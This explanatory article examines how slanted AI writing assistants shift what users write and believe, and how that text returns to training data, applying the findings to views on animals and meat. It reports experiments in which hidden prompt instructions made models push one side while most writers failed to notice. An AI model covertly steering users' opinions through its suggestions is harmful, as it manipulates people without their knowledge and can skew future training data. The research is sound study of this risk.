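# How AI writing assistants shift opinions about animals, and how the resulting text returns to training data

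## What is the loop between writing assistants and training data?

A writing assistant is software in which a language model suggests, drafts or edits text for a person. Language models learn from text, much of it from the public web, where people now publish a good deal of writing they produced with these assistants. A model's suggestions can therefore end up in the training data for later models. If the suggestions favor one side of a disputed question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, that slant can enter the training data too.

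Suppose a woman is answering that question on a public forum. She types "I grew up around farms, and to me", and the assistant suggests "what matters is how the animals live, not whether we eat them." She was going to write about her uncle's pigs, but the suggestion is good enough, so she accepts it, changes a word and posts her reply. Some weeks later, a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, copies the thread. A company filters the copied pages and trains a new model on what is left. When someone else later starts a sentence about meat, the new model suggests an ending.

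The suggested ending favors the view that eating animals is acceptable under a certain condition, even if no one at the company chose that view.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues described this loop early on in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). A model that introduces a particular view into people's writing could make that view more common in future training data, and so make future models more opinionated. They raised this as a possible consequence of their experiment but did not test it. The general pattern is older than language models. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen give the example of algorithms whose house price predictions influence what people pay, and those prices are then used to make the next predictions.

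### The links in order

1. A model has a stance on animals, meaning that its output favours one position, whether or not anyone intended it.
2. The suggestions that the model makes to a writer carry the stance.
3. The writer's text changes, because the writer accepts a suggestion, adapts it or picks up an idea from it.
4. The writer's attitude may change as well.
5. The writer publishes the text, and a developer collects it.
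6. The next model learns from the text and goes on to advise the next writers.

One trip round these links is a model generation.

The loop can run even if the writer's views don't change. If the woman on the forum forgets her sentence as soon as she posts it, the crawler still copies it. If the assistant does change her view of meat, she may argue for that new view next month in a post she writes without an assistant, and a crawler may collect that text too. Software that looks for machine-written text can't detect the model's influence on that post, because a person wrote every word. "Model-influenced text" therefore has to include text that a model wrote, edited or suggested in part, as well as text that people write alone after a model has changed their views.

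### The basic concepts

A language model learns to predict the next word in a sequence, according to *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers. It makes suggestions the same way, by producing a likely continuation of the text so far. The text it learns from is called its training corpus.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a huge and varied corpus for weeks or months, which produces a "base model" with a broad command of language and facts. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model for use, for example by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they don't. The forum reply would most likely enter in pretraining. The new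 model then goes through post-training before another writer uses it, and this can shift the model's stance independently of what it learned from the reply.

A web crawl is a collection of web pages downloaded by a program called a crawler. Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007, publishes one about once a month. Each crawl typically contains more than two billion pages, and anyone may download it for free. OpenAI took more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, its 2020 model, from filtered Common Crawl data.

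A given forum post may still never reach the training data. Common Crawl's *What is a Crawler?* explains how site owners can block the crawler with a few lines in a file called robots.txt. The Mozilla Foundation points out that the crawler prioritizes domains that many other sites link to, and that a growing number of large sites block it. It also notes that developers choose among filtered versions of the crawl instead of training on the raw data. A filter might discard the post as too short or as a duplicate.

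An expressed opinion is the position a text argues for, as readers or a classifier judge it. An attitude is what the writer says when asked separately, usually in a survey. Jakesch and colleagues measured both. They had independent judges label each sentence of a post by the side it took, and after the writing task they asked the writers a survey question on the same issue. The two measures can differ because a writer in a hurry may accept a suggested sentence she doesn't believe, and a writer who rejects every suggestion may still be influenced by an argument she read in one. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people engage with ideas while they write with AI, also distinguishes writers' expressed opinions from their actual ones.

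Researchers usually report the size of a shift as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average). Suppose people who wrote with an assistant average −0.10 on some attitude scale, people who wrote alone average −0.20, and the standard deviation is 0.50. Then d is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, which is usually called small; 0.5 is medium. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58 in 100 assistant users score above the other group's average, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The value of d depends on how much people disagree to begin with, and it applies only to the time of measurement, so a d of 0.2 five minutes after writing could be zero a month later.

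Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Richard Ryder coined the word to name a prejudice. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that similar interests deserve equal weight no matter who has them. Others hold that some preference for one's own species is justified, and some writers use the term neutrally for any ranking of species, justified or not. Researchers can measure speciesism without settling whether it is wrong.

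The examples below use a scale from −1 to +1 for views on how much animals' interests count. At −1, they count for nothing. At 0, animals matter but clearly less than people do. At +1, animals' interests count fully, so a pig's interest in avoiding pain weighs as much as a person's interest in avoiding the same pain. The scale measures views rather than diet, so someone at +0.3 may eat meat every day and feel uneasy about it, and someone at −0.5 may avoid meat for their health.

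### Amplified, dampened or displaced

If the loop affects attitudes to animals, it could do so in at least three ways. It could amplify an attitude, making the average stronger with each model generation, or dampen it, making the average weaker. It could also cause a lasting displacement, in which the average moves once and then stays at its new value. Here is an invented example of each, for a population that starts at +0.20.

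| | Start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | +0.20 | +0.26 | +0.34 | +0.44 |
| Dampened | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Displaced once | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

In the amplified row, each generation multiplies the average by 1.3. This could happen if every model gave the more common view slightly more space than its training text did, and writers followed. In the dampened row, each generation halves the average, which could happen if assistants kept neutralising what people write, turning text that argues for something into text that takes no side. The displaced row could arise if one developer changed its post-training once and the resulting model pulled writers down to +0.10. Later models would learn from text that averages +0.10 and reproduce that average, so the attitude would stay at that level.

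The dampened and displaced populations look identical after one generation. An experiment in which people write once, with one assistant, can show at most this first shift, which is consistent with either pattern. An upward shift is also ambiguous, because it could continue or stop there. Distinguishing these possibilities requires at least a second generation and some idea of how attitudes would have changed anyway, since food prices, news and campaigns also affect them.

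A "stronger" attitude to animals here means one further from the midpoint of the −1 to +1 scale, on whichever side the population already stands, so amplifying an attitude can be bad for animals. The same multiplier of 1.3 takes a population from −0.20 to −0.44 in three generations, which is a stronger attitude but a lower regard for animals' interests. On a scale from 0 (no weight) to 1 (full weight), the same change would be a fall from 0.40 to 0.28, which someone might reasonably call dampened concern.

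Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, make a similar distinction in a mathematical model of people and AI systems that learn from one another. Their loops are self-amplifying when the parties trust each other enough for a belief to build up, and self-diminishing when they don't. Their main concern is lock-in, a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or vanish. Lock-in is partly about how much opinions vary, which an average can hide. If a population is evenly divided between −0.60 and +0.60, the average is zero. An assistant that moved everyone halfway to neutral would leave them at −0.30 and +0.30, halving the disagreement without changing the average. On a lopsided question, with four in five people starting at −0.60 and the rest at +0.60, the same shift would move the average from −0.36 to −0.18.

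### Which links researchers have tested

Researchers have tested most of the links separately, and mostly on subjects other than animals.

The stance of models is an exception, because the direct tests of it are about animals. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested language models with a purpose-built benchmark, text-completion tasks and the questionnaires psychologists use to measure speciesism in people. Earlier arguments relied more on how models learn. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) argued that a model trained on human text would reproduce its patterns, including the euphemisms and stereotypes people use about animals.

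Even if a model has a stance on animals, that stance may not show up in the suggestions a writer sees. Jakesch and colleagues checked for this by having raters label a sample of the suggestions, but they had instructed their model to argue one side, and an ordinary assistant has no such instruction. A model's score on a moral questionnaire is probably only a loose guide to how it would finish a sentence about bacon.

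Researchers have most directly tested the effects on the writer's text and attitude. Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned people to write about whether social media is good for society, either with a slanted assistant or with none, so they could attribute differences between the groups to the assistant. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested public policy topics, including the death penalty and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examined assistants that nobody had slanted on purpose, combining a study of people writing essays with a test in which models revised essays from 2021. Applying any of these findings to meat is an inference. Jakesch and colleagues mention vegetarianism as an opinion that models might reinforce, but they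 leave open whether their findings hold for entrenched views, and views on meat may well be entrenched.

For the publication and collection stages, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures the web as a whole directly. It estimates the share of crawlable pages that contain text a model generated or edited, broken down by language, type of domain and how well connected a site is. We still have to infer how much of that text concerns animals and which side it supports.

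Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, directly tested the last link in the loop, from training text to the next model's stance, on the topic of animals. They trained two small models further on short passages about animal welfare, then measured which conclusions the models preferred. Each test item offered two answers that used nearly the same words about animals but reached different conclusions, so a model could not score well merely by having seen the words before. But each training set held 100 passages, all about animals, while a forum reply in pretraining is one item among billions or trillions, so the results may not carry over.

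Few studies cover the whole loop. Qiu and colleagues observe that earlier work mostly looked at how AI influences people and left out how people influence AI in turn. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* did cover both directions in a laboratory, with a task in which people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy. For attitudes to animals, the evidence for a complete loop has to be combined from different experiments, and the effect can shrink at each step. For example, if writing with an assistant shifts a text about meat by 0.10 on the scale, and one in five texts about meat in a corpus were written that way, the average text about meat in the corpus shifts by only 0.02. The next model learns from that smaller shift, and post-training then adds a separate one.

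## Does writing with a biased assistant change what people say and think?

In the experiments that have tested this most directly, writing with a biased assistant changed both what people wrote and what they thought, though it changed the text more. In a 2023 experiment about social media, a biased assistant moved people's posts towards its side by about half a standard deviation, and their later survey answers by about a fifth of one. A larger 2026 study found that attitudes also shifted on other issues, including the death penalty, where the researchers knew what people had thought beforehand. In both studies, the researchers biased the assistant on purpose.

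### The social media experiment

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person wrote at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers chose this topic because people have mixed views on it and are willing to think it over. A control group of 507 people wrote alone, 508 wrote with an assistant biased toward the view that social media is good, and 491 wrote with one biased toward the view that it is bad.

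The assistant worked like the predictive text in an email program. When a writer stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the assistant sent the text so far to GPT-3. A suggestion of at least two sentences then appeared in grey, letter by letter. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one or keep typing.

The researchers used instructions hidden from the writer to make GPT-3 favor one side. The program inserted a line before the writer's text containing the question of whether social media is good for society and an instruction to explain why it is good (or, for the other group, bad). In early trials, when a writer had argued firmly for the other side, the suggestions still agreed with the writer. So the researchers added another hidden line just before the writer's latest sentence, with an instruction to continue the essay with one sentence explaining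 why social media is good (or bad).

Suppose someone in the "good" group has written three sentences about bullying. With only the opening instruction, the model is likely to continue writing about bullying. Inserting another instruction right before the last sentence makes it more likely to turn to the benefits. Jakesch and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models didn't consistently express the intended opinion.

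Raters then checked a sample of the suggestions. Of the full sentences the model suggested, 86% supported the intended side and 8% were balanced. When the model finished a sentence the writer had begun, only 62% of the completions supported the intended side.

To measure expressed opinion, 500 judges labelled 9,223 sentences from the posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When more than one judge labelled a sentence, their labels agreed 84% of the time. Among people who wrote alone, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad and 28% that it is good. People with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30), and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24).

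The researchers also scored each sentence +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for anything else. Each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 (d = 0.5). Since the control group averaged roughly −0.10, the favourable assistant turned the average post from mildly critical to mildly favourable. The difference already appeared in the opening sentences. Writers with the critical assistant still tended to begin with the good points and end with the bad ones, as the control group did, so the assistant seems to have made their argument more critical without replacing it.

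Some of the effect came from paid participants pressing the tab key to finish sooner. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without help, wrote 25% with the model and accepted 11.5% from it whole. About one in four accepted nothing, while one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the post. The assistant shifted the text by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds. The shift was smaller but still clear among those who took four to six minutes, at 0.20 (d = 0.34). But people chose their own pace, and those who hurried may have cared less about the question to begin with, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the effect would shrink if a hurried writer slowed down.

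The assistant didn't save people much time either. *Reactive Writers* analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from this experiment. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions and deciding what to do with them.

### From the text to the survey

After the writing task, participants answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group, 35% said it was and 33% said it wasn't. Among people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said it was good, a shift of d = 0.22. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by d = 0.19.

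The effect on attitudes was less than half the effect on text. Ten more people in every hundred called social media good after writing with the favourable assistant, and most people probably gave the answer they would have given anyway. Some of the slant in the posts must have come from people who expressed the assistant's view without changing their minds.

The two assistants differed only in their hidden instructions, and they moved people's answers in opposite directions. The control group had no assistant, so simply using one could explain a difference from that group, but it couldn't explain the opposite shifts.

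Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of writers who shared the assistant's view said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% said this, while more than half still called the suggestions balanced, and only 15% said the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise. About a third of the writers who agreed with the assistant thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with a fifth of those who disagreed. This matters for the text that returns to training data, because a writer who sees nothing wrong with a suggestion has no reason to correct it before posting.

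### Five more issues, with earlier attitudes on record

The social media experiment had no good measure of what participants thought beforehand. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask at the start, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. They asked at the end what participants had believed before the discussion, but the assistant had affected these recollections too, by 0.14 standard deviations.

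This doesn't undermine the main result, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, and with about 500 people in each group, the average starting views should have been close. But it is a problem for any result that divides people into those who agreed with the assistant and those who didn't, including the figures above on who noticed the bias. Someone the assistant persuaded may remember having agreed with it all along, and so be counted in the wrong group.

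*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments on this question with 2,582 participants in total. The team preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. Williams-Ceci told PsyPost (*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*) that they did the work partly because these assistants have become so common in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

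In one experiment about standardised testing in education, some participants wrote with a GPT-3.5 assistant that favoured one side, while others read a static list of arguments for that side. The assistant shifted attitudes more than the list did. An earlier preprint of the study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, also concluded that the information in the suggestions didn't fully explain their influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues think part of the effect comes from people working the assistant's views into their own writing.

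That is plausible, but people may simply have paid more attention to the assistant's suggestions than to the list. An assistant offers its arguments one at a time, when the writer is looking for something to say, whereas a reader can skim a list in a few seconds. Either way, a slanted assistant can influence people more than a page that makes the same case.

The other experiment used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Participants had stated their attitudes weeks earlier, so the researchers could compare each person's answers before and after writing. The delay also made people less likely to remember their first answer and feel bound to repeat it. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

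These added issues make it harder to dismiss the 2023 result as peculiar to social media, a subject on which many people can see both sides. Views on the death penalty are often firmer. But the study's abstract gives only the direction of the shifts, not their size, and there is no reason to assume that the d of about 0.2 from the social media experiment applies to all five issues.

### Do warnings help?

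Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and told others about it afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes.

People who read a warning first can watch for slanted sentences and reject them. If they hear about the bias only afterwards, they have to work out how far their views have moved and then move them back, which is difficult if they don't think their views moved.

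The result is stronger evidence against a warning removing most of the effect than against it helping a little. Suppose an assistant shifts attitudes by d = 0.2 and a warning cuts that shift by 28%. The warned and unwarned groups would differ by only 0.056 of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, roughly four times as many in total as took part in both experiments combined. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would lower that number, but researchers could still easily miss a small benefit.

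The 28% figure comes from an experiment in which a warning did work. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people in the United States discuss an economic question with ChatGPT. All of them held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue them out of it over three rounds while staying truthful.

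Before the conversation, some participants saw a blank screen and some read a general note about biases that AI companies try to correct. Others read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, next to a politician from that party.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points among people who saw the blank screen and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest message, a 28% reduction in persuasion (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who reversed their view completely was 34.4% in the first group and 22.1% in the second. The milder message about the opposing party reduced persuasion nearly as much as the strongest one, and both reduced it more than the general note did. People who read the strongest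 message also wrote more and argued back more.

At least two things might explain why this warning helped when those about writing assistants did not. First, a chatbot's reply disputing what you have just said is plainly persuasion, so you can resist it once warned, whereas a grey half-sentence at the cursor looks more like help with typing. Second, the warning specified which way the model leaned and tied that lean to a party the reader already distrusted. These two studies don't show whether such a warning would protect people who write with an assistant. Even in the chat experiment, about 72% of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning.

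In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) looked at whether warnings change what writers do with AI-generated text. They asked people in the UK to write a paragraph on a political proposition, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another from what the writer had supplied. Writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose which of the two they preferred. Nobody had instructed the models to take a side, but in the main study they made writers' opinions look more extreme to readers, which most writers said they didn't want.

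In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to click past a notice before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. In one version, they read that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw no notice edited the AI's paragraph 23.1% of the time and preferred it to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the notices reliably changed either figure. Röttger and colleagues didn't test whether the writers' attitudes had changed, so this is evidence only about the text, which is what a crawler collects.

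Changing the model's output reduced the push towards extremity more than warning the writer did. Röttger and colleagues generated several paragraphs and showed the writer the one that best matched her own stance, as predicted by a model trained on readers' ratings. This reduced the push by 54.6%, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph less often, 48.8% of the time instead of 58.9%. A short instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference.

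### People who accept nothing

Scientific American reported that, in the 2026 study, attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text. Reading the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes, but the result is hard to interpret because this group was self-selected.

For example, suppose half of all writers score +0.40 on the scale of concern for animals and half score 0, so the average is +0.20. An assistant suggests sentences defending meat-eating. The writers at 0 accept some of them, and the writers at +0.40 reject them all. The writers who accepted nothing then score 0.20 higher than the whole control group, so the assistant seems to have made them care more about animals, even though nobody changed their mind.

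If researchers know people's earlier attitudes, they can remove much of this error by measuring how far each person moved. Some error remains because people who reject every suggestion may have firmer views or know more about the issue, and so might have changed differently over those weeks even without an assistant. The ideal comparison would be with people in the control group who would also have rejected every suggestion, but researchers can't identify them.

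In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré, Naaman and Jakesch used logs from the social media experiment to sort both the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text by people who used it. What those people typed on the topic themselves, rather than accepted from the assistant, still came to about 7.5%. Across all topics, each suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the finished post, nearly two of them typed by the writer.

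These last figures don't prove that the suggestions caused the words. The assistant based its suggestions on what people had already written, so someone who opened with a story about addiction would have received more suggestions about addiction and then continued her story. The comparison between the two assistants is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about harms such as loneliness and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and family.

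The 19 people interviewed for the same study, who used a similar assistant, described how this can happen. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's cheerful view and set out to argue against it, but still ended up writing about the points the assistant had raised, an influence that a log of accepted words would not show.

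### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

People in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Jakesch and colleagues tried to limit this by not asking their main survey question straight after the writing task. When they asked participants what the study was investigating, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on people's opinions. Most thought it was about views on social media or how people use writing assistants.

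Warning participants about the bias did not reduce the assistant's influence, which also counts against this explanation. Participants who wanted to do well would have had good reason to move away from the assistant's position after learning that it was biased. Some may instead have thought the researchers expected them to be influenced, but it would be odd if that cancelled out the move away every time.

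### How much carries over to everyday writing?

The biases in these experiments were much stronger than those a typical user would meet. Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong manipulation to find out what such assistants could do, and their assistant supported one side in 86% of its full sentences. A product without a set bias might lean only slightly, or in different directions on different questions. We can't estimate its effect by scaling down the result for a strong bias, because nobody has measured how the effect grows with the strength of the bias.

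Participants used the assistant only once, for a few minutes. Jakesch and colleagues point out that people will use real assistants repeatedly, and that others will read what they write. Repeated use could add to the first shift, or it could add very little if the people who are easily moved all move the first time. Naaman told Science News that large numbers of people using the same biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy. That would require the assistants people use to lean the same way. If one product favours meat eating and another opposes it, their effects on the average will partly cancel, as the effects of the two social media assistants would have if the same population had used both.

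The participants may not have been typical writers either. In the social media experiment they were about 38 years old on average, six in ten leaned liberal, and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree. They were paid $1.50 for a task of about six minutes, and nobody they knew would read the post. Someone writing under their own name on a subject they care about might check the suggestions more carefully. Röttger and colleagues raise the same concern about their own participants. But people write plenty of real posts in a hurry, and in the 2023 experiment the fastest writers' text shifted most.

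In the social media experiment, participants took the survey minutes after writing, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in opinion was probably temporary.

### Replications and related experiments

The two studies that measured attitudes come from overlapping teams. Mor Naaman of Cornell worked on both, and *Reactive Writers* shares authors and data with the 2023 experiment. The 2026 study did test the effect on new people and new issues, but the attitude result would be more reassuring if researchers with no stake in the first study also found it. Evidence on what people write comes from a wider range of groups.

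In a small study, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 participants each wrote once with an AI suggestion and once without. With a suggestion, their texts shared more words with the AI's text, had more similar grammar and more often expressed the same feeling about the same aspect of the subject. The last effect was the clearest, with the match rising from 0.040 to 0.092 (p = 0.004).

In the same experiment, overall similarity of meaning rose from 0.642 to 0.676, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). With so few participants, that is weak evidence that meaning stayed the same. Most of the AI's influence came from an analytical task in which it supplied a complete answer. In a creative task, where it offered only a framework, the match in feeling was the only measure that rose significantly. An assistant that answers "is it wrong to eat meat?" in full may therefore have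 more influence than one that suggests how to organise an answer.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports results on attitudes, but its method is less like ordinary co-writing. It combines a short writing task and autocomplete with a scenario that an AI generates for the participant to make a distant policy risk feel close. A comparison group did a placebo task. The researchers ran the study twice and found larger effects on attitudes the second time, after changing the scenario and the software, increasing the writing time from six minutes to seven, and requiring a minimum number of words.

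To find out whether better software explained the increase, the researchers looked at the placebo groups, whose task had stayed the same. Those participants rated the new system no better than the old one, and slightly worse on four of six measures. The researchers concluded that an improved interface couldn't explain the increase. That seems too quick, because an extra minute of writing might make a task more persuasive without making anyone like the software more. If changes this small can alter the result, then the d of about 0.2 from 2023 describes one assistant and one task, and a version about meat could produce a larger or smaller effect for reasons unrelated to the topic.

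## Why do attitudes shift, and would they shift about animals and meat?

Nobody has established why people's attitudes shift when they write with a slanted assistant, and nobody appears to have tested whether attitudes about animals or meat shift this way. Psychologists have several possible explanations, and only some of them imply that the effect would be weak on a subject people deal with at every meal.

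### Five explanations

Suppose the woman on the forum, who accepted the suggestion that "what matters is how the animals live, not whether we eat them," takes a survey an hour later and reports being more comfortable with eating meat than she would otherwise have been.

The sentence may have given her a new argument. Perhaps she had never separated how an animal lives from whether someone eats it, and found the distinction convincing. Or she may have deferred to the assistant because the sentence was well put and seemed to come from someone who knew about farming.

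The remaining explanations start from what she did. According to self-perception theory, people who are unsure what they think work it out partly from their own behaviour, as an onlooker would. She posted a sentence defending well-kept farms, so she concludes that she must approve of them. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. If she privately thought that eating animals was wrong, the post would bother her, and softening her view is one way to relieve the discomfort. According to the biased scanning explanation, she remembers good farms when she answers the survey because she has just spent a minute thinking about them and no time thinking about slaughterhouses.

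Each explanation implies something different about who should shift and what should prevent it.

| Explanation | Who should shift most | What should shrink the shift |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | People who haven't met the arguments before | Knowing the arguments already |
| Deference | People who take the assistant for an expert | Learning that it is biased |
| Self-perception | People with weak views who accept a lot of text | Accepting nothing |
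| Dissonance | People who freely wrote something they disagreed with | Having someone else to blame for it |
| Biased scanning | People who thought mostly about one side | Thinking of reasons for the other side |

More than one of these could be at work in the same person.

### What the co-writing results favour

If people shifted only because they met new arguments, reading those arguments in a list should shift them as much as writing with the assistant. In the standardised testing experiment, the assistant moved answers by nearly half a point on a five-point scale and the list moved them less, though people may have skimmed it. Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that arguments explain everything. Human co-writers tend to persuade each other gradually, but posts in the social media experiment leaned the assistant's way from the first sentence. This is weaker evidence than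 it looks, because a writer can accept a slanted opening without being convinced by it, and the researchers measured attitudes only after the writing was over.

Some writers got ideas from the assistant. One person interviewed for *Reactive Writers* said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own.

There is also some evidence that writers defer to the assistant. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 84% of writers who shared the assistant's opinion said the assistant was knowledgeable. One interviewee in *Reactive Writers* thought the suggestions seemed to come from someone who had researched the topic, and after a few sentences began pressing the tab key without reading to the end. But if trust in the assistant's expertise caused the shift in opinions, warnings that it was biased should have reduced the shift, and they did not.

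The simplest version of self-perception theory does not easily explain why opinions shifted among people who accepted no suggestions. According to PsyPost, they made up about 30% of participants in the standardised testing experiment. Self-selection makes that group's shift hard to interpret, though, and its members still wrote an essay. Someone who reads a suggestion about hens and then types her own sentence about them can draw conclusions about herself from what she typed. Jakesch and colleagues thought the large influence on people who often accepted suggestions supported self-perception, but those people were also more likely to have agreed with the assistant in the first place.

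Dissonance requires people to write things they don't believe, but the interviewees mostly accepted sentences they agreed with or didn't object to. They also felt free to delete anything, and although freedom of choice normally strengthens dissonance, a writer who feels no discomfort has none to resolve. Telling people afterwards that the assistant was biased should have given them an excuse for what they wrote, but it made no detectable difference to their attitudes.

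Biased scanning fits the results best. It can explain why attitudes shift even in people who accept no suggestions, and why warnings fail, since knowing that the suggestions lean one way doesn't bring the missing reasons to mind. Interviews in *Reactive Writers* also support it. People described moving from asking "What do I think about this?" to asking "Do I agree with this suggestion?", and one said they "started thinking less about the pros". Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds of an average session. The researchers estimated from pauses in the control group's typing that suggestions would have been visible to those writers for only 72 seconds, so people with an assistant probably spent about 40 extra seconds reading and judging them. Posts written with an assistant also covered a narrower range of topics.

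None of this shows that the narrower thinking caused the change in the survey answers. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) gives some further reason for caution. It describes an experiment in which a chatbot presented the same arguments in different styles, one of which used reflective questions to help people convince themselves. Views moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points in every style. If coming up with one's own reasons were especially persuasive, the reflective questions should have moved views more than the other styles did.

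Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 co-writing study, told PsyPost that her team's experiments were not designed to separate dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning. A new experiment could try to separate them by dividing people into three groups. One group would read the suggestions without writing, another would copy out sentences that a researcher had chosen, and the last would write with the assistant and then list reasons for the opposite side before the survey. If the shift vanished only in the last group, biased scanning would be the most likely cause.

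### Why meat might be different

Genetically modified food is the closest topic to animals and meat that anyone has tested. It was one of four issues in an experiment with 1,097 people, so only about 270 wrote about it, and they were split among several groups. It's also less personal than meat, because people can change their minds about it without changing what they eat.

Many people care about animals and don't want them to suffer, but still eat them. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. Some people manage it by not connecting the food with the animal, and others by justifying the habit, usually on the grounds that eating meat is necessary for health, natural for humans, normal in society and nice. Researchers use a questionnaire to measure how strongly people endorse these "four Ns", as in a survey of 520 people covered in FoodNavigator-Asia's *Men more likely than women to justify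 meat-eating, Turkish study finds* (2026). Hoffman (2023), a master's thesis that reviews some of this research, describes people who like meat as dwelling on its benefits and disregarding the ethical concerns.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect on attitudes to meat than on attitudes to social media. Someone who eats meat every evening can infer what she thinks of it from 365 dinners a year, so a single forum post shouldn't count for much. People also hold on more firmly to attitudes they consider part of who they are, which applies to cattle farmers and vegans alike. And people have rehearsed the arguments, so a meat eater who sees a suggestion about suffering pigs may already have an answer about protein.

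That last reason doesn't apply equally in both directions. An assistant that defends meat gives a meat eater justifications she may already be looking for. She would probably accept more of its suggestions, since the writers in the interviews accepted what they agreed with, but her attitude would have less room to shift because she already favors meat. The assistant could therefore change what she publishes a good deal while barely changing her opinion.

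One reason to expect a larger effect is that many people have thought little about farmed animals. Someone may be sure that she will keep eating chicken but have no view on whether a hen needs space to dust-bathe. Arguments on questions like that are more likely to be new to her, and self-perception theory predicts the most change where attitudes are weak. The meat paradox could also add to the effect, because a person who loves animals and enjoys eating meat already knows reasons for each side, and an assistant only has to keep bringing up one set.

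I suspect the effect depends heavily on the question. Most people probably have a firm answer to "Is it wrong to eat meat?" Their views on "Should farmers be allowed to keep hens in cages?" or "Do fish suffer when they suffocate?" may be much easier to influence, though answers to all three would count as writing about animals.

### Chatbots that argue about meat

The nearest direct evidence comes from experiments in which people talked to a chatbot. In the one closest to current assistants, *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption after chatting with a large language model* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025), 101 people answered questions about meat before and after a short conversation with ChatGPT-4o. Afterwards they were less committed to eating meat and believed less strongly that it is necessary and natural, but their beliefs that it is normal and nice did not weaken.

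This pattern makes sense if arguments caused the change. Whether people need meat to stay healthy is partly a factual matter, and a chatbot can offer facts about it. It can do little about how meat tastes or what other people eat. But the researchers compared people's answers before and after the conversation, and people who have just discussed meat for several minutes may guess the purpose of the second set of questions and adjust their answers. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

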